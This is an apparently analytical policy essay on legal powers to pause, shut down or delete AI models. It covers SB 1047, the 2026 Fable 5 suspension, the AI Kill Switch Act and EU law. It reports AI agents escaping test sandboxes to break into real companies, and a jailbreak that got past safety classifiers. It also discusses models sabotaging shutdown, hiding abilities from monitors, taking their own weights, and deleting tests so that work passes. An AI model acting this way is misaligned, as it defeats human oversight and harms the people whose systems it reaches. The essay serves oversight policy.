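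The attorney general would probably have won that argument, but a finding of imminent risk supports an order to stop selling access at least as well as it supports an order to destroy the weights. Shutting the model down would have ended the hospitals' exposure the same day. To justify deletion, the attorney general would have needed evidence that the company could not keep the weights secure or would restart the model despite a court order. Neither committee's summary of the clause includes a requirement that the judge make either finding before choosing deletion over shutdown.

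| Text of the bill | Was deletion an express remedy? | What the attorney general had to show | Model kept only for testing | Model released to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 and June 20 | Yes | A violation, and either harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No deletion if the company met its other duties | Deletion possible if the court found the risk imminent |
| July 3, as Foley summarised it | Yes | A violation; the summary gives no further condition | No deletion if the company met its other duties | Deletion possible without proof of imminent risk |
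| Final text, August 29 | No | A violation, for an injunction or other relief | Deletion very unlikely, even if security was poor | Deletion possible only if the court read it into the general words |

Deletion is easiest to justify when a model is poorly secured. The final text required protections against unauthorised access that were appropriate to the risk, including from "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. A company that left the hospital model on a badly protected server would have violated the act without ever releasing it. The definition of critical harm also covered harm that a developer enabled through "storage" of a model, so the drafters evidently recognised that a model could be dangerous even when nobody was running it. A court would presumably have ordered better security first. But if the company could not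 provide it, shutting down the model would not have stopped a thief from taking it, and the attorney general would have had to rely on the general words to ask for deletion.

### What supporters and opponents argued about

Deletion drew little attention for such a severe remedy. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's 38-page analysis, the discussion of enforcement mentions deletion in one sentence and includes no comment on it from supporters or opponents. The two sides argued mostly over which models the bill covered, what developers had to certify, and the requirement to be able to shut a model down.

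The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, because they might be liable for uses they could not control. It thought the user who meant to do harm should be liable instead. The early definition of a full shutdown covered a model and its derivatives on all computers and storage devices held by the developer or by a company that rented out computing power. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open-weight models feared that only developers who kept their weights private could comply. An amendment on June 5 exempted copies obtained under a general public licence, but the Chamber found the exemption hard to interpret and insufficient.

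The Assembly privacy committee then rewrote the definition to exclude derivatives beyond the developer's control. It told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". This answered the practical objection but did not solve the safety problem. If the company had published the hospital model's weights, it could have complied with a shutdown order by switching off its own copies while everyone else kept running theirs. A deletion order would have had the same weakness and harmed the company much more.

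Shutdown and deletion also remained legally distinct throughout the bill's drafting. Even the early definition of a shutdown required only "the cessation of operation" of a model, so a developer could comply and keep the file. The final text added that developers should consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital might, for example, rely on a model to read scans even if the same model could attack the hospital. The developer could restore the service after a shutdown if the disruption proved worse than the risk, but not after deleting the model.

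Opponents also had a more basic objection. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee replied that leading researchers and company executives had themselves warned of such dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted "legislation with real teeth", and the Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if it waited for actual harm. These are good arguments for letting a court act on an imminent risk instead of waiting for casualties, but they do little to settle whether the court should order a model deleted or only shut down. A shutdown would have met most of the supporters' stated concerns. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that developers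 should be ready to shut a model down if necessary, but did not ask for deletion in the quoted part of its letter.

### The veto and the law that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Foley reports that Newsom raised concerns about which models the bill covered. The bill he vetoed no longer contained an express deletion power, so the veto is poor evidence of what he would have thought of one.

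His concern would still matter in any attempt to revive the proposal. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that models above the threshold might prove harmless, and that a model trained with a tenth as much computing might one day be capable of a critical harm. A threshold that catches some harmless models is tolerable if the result is extra testing, but it is a weak basis for deciding which models a court may destroy. A deletion power would need to depend mainly on what a particular model can do.

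Wiener tried again with SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, and the bill treats some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents.

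An employee who knew about the hospital model could therefore report it, but the events of 2026 suggest that SB 53 largely left open what the state could then do about the model. A year after signing the law, Newsom was asking whether developers should have to be able to switch their models off, which SB 1047 would have required from the start.

### Court-ordered pauses in place of deletion

Newsom put that question to a working group he set up by executive order in September 2026. He gave the group two months to suggest how California could strengthen its AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws partly on Politico's reporting, describes the responses of two companies that any new law would affect.

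Anthropic's letter of October 15 also proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could stop the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. Anthropic wanted outside auditors to work inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund that the companies would contribute to. It also wanted large developers to publish risk reports at least every six months.

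Under the proposal as reported, the state could act because a model was dangerous, whether or not its developer had broken a rule. According to the letter, the government should be able to go to court "when a review finds a model poses a serious risk." That is closer to a product recall than anything in SB 1047. The attorney general could act against the hospital model even if the company had followed every safety procedure and had never released it, provided the risk was near enough in time. "Near-term" would cause some of the same trouble as "imminent", since a test measures what a model can do, not when somebody will use it. But a mistake would do much less harm, because the court could lift a pause that turned out to be unnecessary.

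A pause also has to let the developer try to fix the model. The final text of SB 1047 let a developer keep evaluating a model that was too dangerous to use. An order stopping all work on the hospital model would prevent the company from looking for a way to remove its hacking ability, so a court would need to make an exception for safety research. The court would also have to say who could hold the weights during the pause and how securely, because someone who stole them could use the model despite the order.

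Anthropic agreed that every leading company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but warned that a law focused only on shutdown could give false comfort. It also favoured narrower measures, such as stopping a single AI agent or cutting off one customer. These would be enough for most misuse. If one customer were using the hospital model to plan an attack, closing that account would remove the immediate threat without interrupting anyone else's work. This would not help if many customers could do the same.

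OpenAI sent its recommendations on October 20. It supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but according to Politico it did not support court orders to block risky models. This difference from Anthropic's recommendations matters most when a company and the state disagree about a test result. OpenAI's recommendations would require the developer of the hospital model to have a way to switch it off, but would give the attorney general no new power to force a shutdown. Under Anthropic's, a judge could order the company to stop, and the weights would still exist when the order ended.

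## Emergency orders that stop a model, and what triggers them

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to Newsom, the federal government had already forced a leading model off the market once, without going to court. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. A month later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would expressly allow the government to order such a stop. Neither measure involved deletion, and the bill would require a company that received an order to keep the weights.

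### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic ran it behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

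Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

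The directive had the effect of a shutdown, though it did not order one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. A company that could screen users by nationality might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed such controls.

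Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. It said the government had given only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstrated exploit for one of them. If those results are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the suspension kept from them.

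Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own case. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous systems, notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An executive order on AI, signed a week earlier, did not provide one. The government could have argued that a bypass found within three days of release was a sign of worse to come, particularly as Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government may also have had further evidence, and the public record doesn't show whether it was right.

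To settle the matter, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the directive. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government early access to test future models.

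If the Commerce Department had instead ordered Anthropic to destroy the weights, which the two models shared, the cyber defenders using Mythos 5 would have lost their tool because of a flaw in the safeguards around Fable 5. The repair would have been useless, because a classifier is a separate system and there would have been no model to put behind it. Nobody could have run the Amazon technique on Fable 5 again to compare the results with those of weaker models. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but they could not have run those tests on a deleted model.

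Deletion would have protected against someone stealing the weights and running the model without the classifier. But as Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about what people could get from the public service, and disabling the service dealt with that the same evening.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also cited the June episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

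In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers a system only if the company offers it to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

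Broadband Breakfast takes the bill's revenue test to mean revenue from the system in question. On that reading, the bill would not cover a model in the year of its release, so it would not have covered Fable 5, which was three days old when the directive arrived. "Such technology" could also mean all of a company's large systems together, which seems closer to what the sponsors wanted. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the point, because the bill requires it to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Its cybersecurity agency would do this work, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*.

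Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill defines this as any of four occurrences outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
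- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

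Under the bill, if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order the company to take proportionate action. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated set of responses. These start with slowing a model down, limiting its users or reducing its computing power, and escalate to disabling one ability, suspending the model and shutting it down. Operations that depend on the model might move to a backup or an earlier version.

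Companies would prepare these responses for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident has happened. The power is therefore narrower than Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested in praising the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". It is also broader in one way, because only one of the four types of incident requires anyone to have suffered harm.

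### A duty to keep the weights

Under Lieu's bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (records of how the system ran). By contrast, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy its algorithms. A company that destroyed its model after receiving an order under the bill would violate that order and could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. DHS would check compliance through audits, telemetry, on-site inspections or other forensic work.

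Lieu's office explains the duty as a way to learn from failures. With the weights and the records, investigators can put the model back in the same situation to see whether it behaves the same way, and test whether a proposed repair works. With the records alone, they could learn what happened but probably couldn't tell whether it would happen again.

The duty begins only with an order, so a company that wanted to hide a fault could delete the model during the 15 days it has to report the incident. The bill does not mention checkpoints or training data, set a security standard for the stored weights, or specify when the duty ends or when a company may restart the model. These omissions are common. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained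 what must be preserved or when operation may resume.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. If the June directive had been an order under the bill, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to ask for reconsideration and could have waited until the following Friday for an answer, with Fable 5 offline throughout. This process may or may not be fair, but the model would still exist, so a company that won its appeal could restart it.

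The bill probably would not have applied in June. Nobody had died, the model had not resisted a shutdown, and it had done what its users asked. DHS might have argued that a jailbroken model acts against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of a loss of control. Anthropic would have replied that Amazon's researchers had been testing the model, and that the bill excludes structured testing. The same exclusion makes it harder to apply the bill to the Hugging Face breach, the other event that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

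Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which would cover cases like these more easily. Stanciuc describes it as similar to the company's proposal to California, with the Commerce Department apparently taking the state attorney general's role. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the leaked draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of the most advanced models. He doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override.

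### Harm, events and forecasts

A government can order a model stopped after harm occurs, after a specified event such as a loss of control, or on the basis of a forecast. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the first two triggers. Anthropic's proposals rely on forecasts, as did the "imminent risk" condition in SB 1047 and, in effect, the June directive. Perez uses a much simpler device, the stop button on an escalator, to illustrate what can go wrong. In February 2026 a man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the button, and he later died. Anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure people.

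The choice of trigger matters a good deal for the hospital-hacking model from earlier sections, and for some other cases.

| Case | Harm that has happened | Specified event | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital model is on sale, with no attack yet | No | No, if it only does what users ask | Yes |
| A customer uses it to cause $150 million of damage | Yes | No, for the same reason | Yes, if testers had found the ability |
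| Fable 5 in June 2026 | No | Probably not | Yes, in the government's view |
| An agent widens its own permissions but damages nothing | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A model hides a dangerous ability from its testers | No | Only if somebody notices | No |

The grounds for an emergency order are easiest to prove after harm has happened, and few people would object to stopping a model that had just killed ten patients. But an order that waits for this proof comes too late to save them. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the first incident may also be the worst, and shutting the model down afterwards would do little for the victims.

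A trigger that requires actual harm can also stop models that aren't unusually dangerous. If a hospital connected an ordinary model to the wrong machine, or a bank gave a trading agent the wrong limits, the model would be involved in the loss, but a different model might have done the same. Popular models are also more likely to meet the trigger. If many small losses can be added together to reach the $100 million, which the bill doesn't specify, a model with 200 million users would reach it with an average loss of fifty cents per user.

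A trigger based on events allows action before anyone is hurt, but only if somebody notices the event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with outside evaluators. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. An authority relying on an event-based trigger could not have acted on the January incident for about seven months, even with a cooperative company.

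The exclusion for testing leaves another gap. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A lawyer could argue that a test on the open internet is not "in a controlled environment" and so does not count as red-teaming, but it would still seem to be "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The exclusion has a good reason behind it, since red-teamers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour and companies would do less red-teaming if every success could bring a shutdown order. It might be better to exclude only tests whose effects stay inside the test.

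The bill's definition of lost control can also catch trivial behaviour, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. For example, if a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, it has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary's action must be proportionate, which reduces the problem because the Secretary could respond mildly or not at all. A deletion power would need a stricter trigger, because deletion can't be scaled down to fit a minor incident.

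Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models from different companies. Perez found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them, which suggests that failures to stop are common. The data can't show how common wrongful stops are, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out harmless systems stopped without good reason.

### How often a flagged model would be dangerous

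Only a forecast would allow the state to act against the hospital model before an attack. It is also where wrongful stops are most likely, even with a good test. Suppose that 2% of models are truly dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

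18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Almost three in four flagged models would be safe. There are so many more safe models than dangerous ones that even a decent test, which wrongly flags only a small share of the safe ones, would produce more false alarms than correct detections.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first one, the share of models that are dangerous. If that share were 10%, about two thirds of the models flagged by the same test would be dangerous. Nobody knows the real share. The test's error rates can't be measured either, because nobody has a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe.

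A second test would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 87% of the models that failed both would be dangerous, although nearly four of the 20 dangerous ones would now get through. In practice the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. An authority that shut down all 67 flagged models could keep testing them and return the safe ones to service, much as Fable 5 returned in July. Deleting them would rule out further testing and destroy 2.7 safe models for every dangerous one. If each had cost as much to train as Grok 4, retraining the safe ones would cost about $1.3 billion for every dangerous model destroyed, not counting the lost use.

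One difficulty is deciding what counts as "dangerous". After the June episode, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how much it helps an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same things. Anthropic had just lost its newest product for nineteen days, so it may not be the best judge of where to set the threshold, but the first criterion seems right because an attacker can switch to an equally capable model.

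### What the evidence looks like in practice

Real risk assessments are much less precise than a test with known error rates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers, among other risks, whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend, which is called misalignment. Its main claims are matters of degree, such as that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that harm from it would be "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report also lists weaknesses in its own assessment, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

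In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

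The reviewers acknowledged that their review had limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called the exercise "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A judge who read this review could reach opposite results depending on which side had the burden of proof. The state would lose if it had to show that the models were dangerous, since the reviewers thought the risk was low, but Anthropic might well lose if it had to show that they were safe, since the reviewers thought its evidence could not rule out the danger. A forecast trigger therefore needs a rule about the burden of proof as much as a definition of risk. Putting the burden on the developer may be tolerable for a short pause, but for deletion it could mean destroying models mainly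 because nobody yet knows how to prove them safe.

Better access should improve the evidence. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to get access like that of the company's employees, which the reviewers of the misalignment section had not had. For a later review, of the risk that AI speeds up AI research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even evaluators with far more information than a court would normally see could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold, and they could keep investigating only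 while the models still existed.

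## What European authorities can order

The European Union (EU) already has some of the powers that the American bills would create. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can, without first going to court, require a developer to take an advanced model off the market. Older laws on product safety and data protection give authorities further powers. Unlike the AI Act's rules on models, those laws expressly mention destruction or erasure, but their drafters had faulty goods and personal records in mind.

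### Taking a model off the market

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, which it defines in *Article 3*. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model inside it is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

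An order would normally follow several earlier steps. The AI Office can start by requesting documents under *Article 91*. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting a board of member-state representatives. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation. The Commission can demand technical access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts. It may need the experts, because the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

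*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with certain duties under the Act, adopt mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively binding, because if the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For mitigation measures, the evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. The Commission can therefore act on foreseeable harm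 without showing that it is imminent. But the definition depends on what the most advanced models can do. Under a literal reading, the hospital-hacking model from earlier sections could stop posing a systemic risk once newer models overtook it, even if the hospitals had fixed none of their vulnerabilities.

Article 93 requires this finding only for mitigation measures. The next item on its list, withdrawal and recall, is subject only to the general condition that measures be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission would need stronger grounds to request a filter than to request the withdrawal of the whole model. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate.

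Recall is the most severe measure on the list, but it almost certainly does not include destroying the weights. The Act defines recall for systems but not for models. Recalling a system means returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer could do all of these and keep the weights, and returning a system leaves the provider holding it.

If a developer had repeatedly failed to protect a model's weights from theft, the Commission could argue that deletion is a "mitigation measure", a term the Act leaves open. The developer would answer that legislators listed the drastic measures separately and left destruction out. The developer's reading seems better. Deletion could still happen by agreement, because Article 93 lets a developer offer commitments during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding. A company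 facing a long investigation might offer to delete a model it no longer sells, much as companies agreed to most of the FTC's deletion orders.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

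Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a December 4 Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2 excludes testing before release more broadly. These exclusions let developers experiment without first meeting rules meant for products. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

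The Commission could also argue that the agents were being tested in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover, because they attacked real companies over the internet. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data about a system's intended use. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, since OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their agents inside a closed test. The Commission has a stronger case wherever the model under test was already on sale, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. Whether the exclusion applies will also matter to other developers, including Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

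Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will gain little power over an unreleased model. Withdrawal and recall concern products on the market, so neither affects a model that only the developer's staff can use. The Commission could ask for better containment and fine the company, but the developer would keep the weights and could still use them.

### "Destroying the product"

EU product safety law lets authorities require a product's destruction. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) governs how authorities check goods such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment. Under Article 16, an authority that finds a product unsafe for users, or in breach of EU product rules, must require the company to take "appropriate and proportionate" corrective action. This can include warnings, withdrawal, recall and "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". The AI Act extends the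 regulation to AI systems by treating them as products, but does not extend it to models in this way.

The AI Act also has its own procedure for dangerous systems in Article 79. A national authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority gives the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not, the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions. Article 79 does not mention destruction, so a national authority would have to rely on Article 16 of the older regulation to order it.

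In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office the same power over the best-known AI products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT and Claude fit that description. For these systems the AI Office has the powers of a national product safety authority, expressly including those listed in Article 16, so at least on paper it can order OpenAI to destroy a product.

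In addition to ordinary fines, the Omnibus allows daily penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company takes the ordered corrective action. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million for each day it does not comply.

The harder question is whether destroying a system means destroying the model inside it. An authority could argue that a chatbot without its model is an empty web page, and that deleting the web page while sparing the weights would destroy nothing of importance. That is true, but there are three strong objections:

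- The AI Act regulates models separately, and Article 93 omits destruction. If the AI Office could delete a model by calling it part of a system, the limits of Article 93 would mean little for any company that builds a chatbot on its own model.
- Several products may share one set of weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so deletion could also destroy products that the authority had found nothing wrong with.
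- Article 16 lets the company render the product inoperable instead. Disconnecting the model from the service achieves that, and a rule of proportionality favours the milder of two measures that work equally well.

The third objection is probably decisive in most cases. It would fail if the danger were theft of the stored weights, but Article 16 is about what happens when people use a product as intended or in ways its maker can foresee, which does not include stealing a file from the maker's servers.

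The AI Office also cannot order corrective action without a breach of the AI Act, and few of the Act's rules currently apply to a dangerous chatbot. A recital limits the Article 79 procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that breach transparency duties (SpringLex, 2024). Whether a system is legally "high-risk" depends mainly on the use its provider intends, such as selecting job applicants. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products.

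A new ban on systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. If an app does nothing except undress people in photographs, an order for its maker to destroy it would be easy to defend, because the public would lose nothing of value. But the app may run on a general image model that designers use for lawful work, and according to one of the Omnibus's recitals, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical capability itself. An order to delete that model would therefore be much harder to defend.

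### Erasing a model that contains personal data

Data protection is the only field where European regulators have openly discussed erasing an entire model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls how organisations handle information about identifiable people. Under Article 58(2), national data protection authorities can order an organisation to erase personal data and ban it from processing that data, temporarily or permanently. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can order erasure even if none of the people concerned has asked for it.

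Article 58(2) covers personal data and does not mention models, so whether an authority can use it to order a model's deletion depends on whether the weights contain personal data. Developers long assumed that they did not. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) challenged this assumption by pointing to attacks that work backwards from a model to its training data. In one, researchers reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model well enough for skilled workers to pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time. Other attacks reveal only whether someone's record was in the training data, but even that can be sensitive if the data came from a hospital.

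Veale and colleagues compared a vulnerable model to records in which a code replaces each name. EU law still treats such records as personal data, because somebody with the key can link them to people. Similarly, somebody who already has some information about a person may be able to use it to recover more from the model. If the comparison holds, people would have a right to have their data erased from the model. The argument was partly speculative in 2018, and they acknowledged that nobody had documented such an attack outside research. It became harder to dismiss after researchers extracted thousands of training passages from ChatGPT.

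In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity must show that the chances of extracting people's data from the model and of obtaining it through ordinary queries are both insignificant. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

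Under the opinion, if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. In judging proportionality, it can consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining the model. The GDPR already allows authorities to order deletion, but the EDPB treats it as a last resort.

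If a developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the training was unlawful. The firm behind the bird app would lose its whole model under the FTC's usual wording. A European authority could fine the firm and order it to delete the private photographs, but would have to leave the model alone if nobody could extract personal data from it. The European approach avoids destroying a harmless model over a tiny share of its data, but it also lets a company keep a valuable model that it trained unlawfully.

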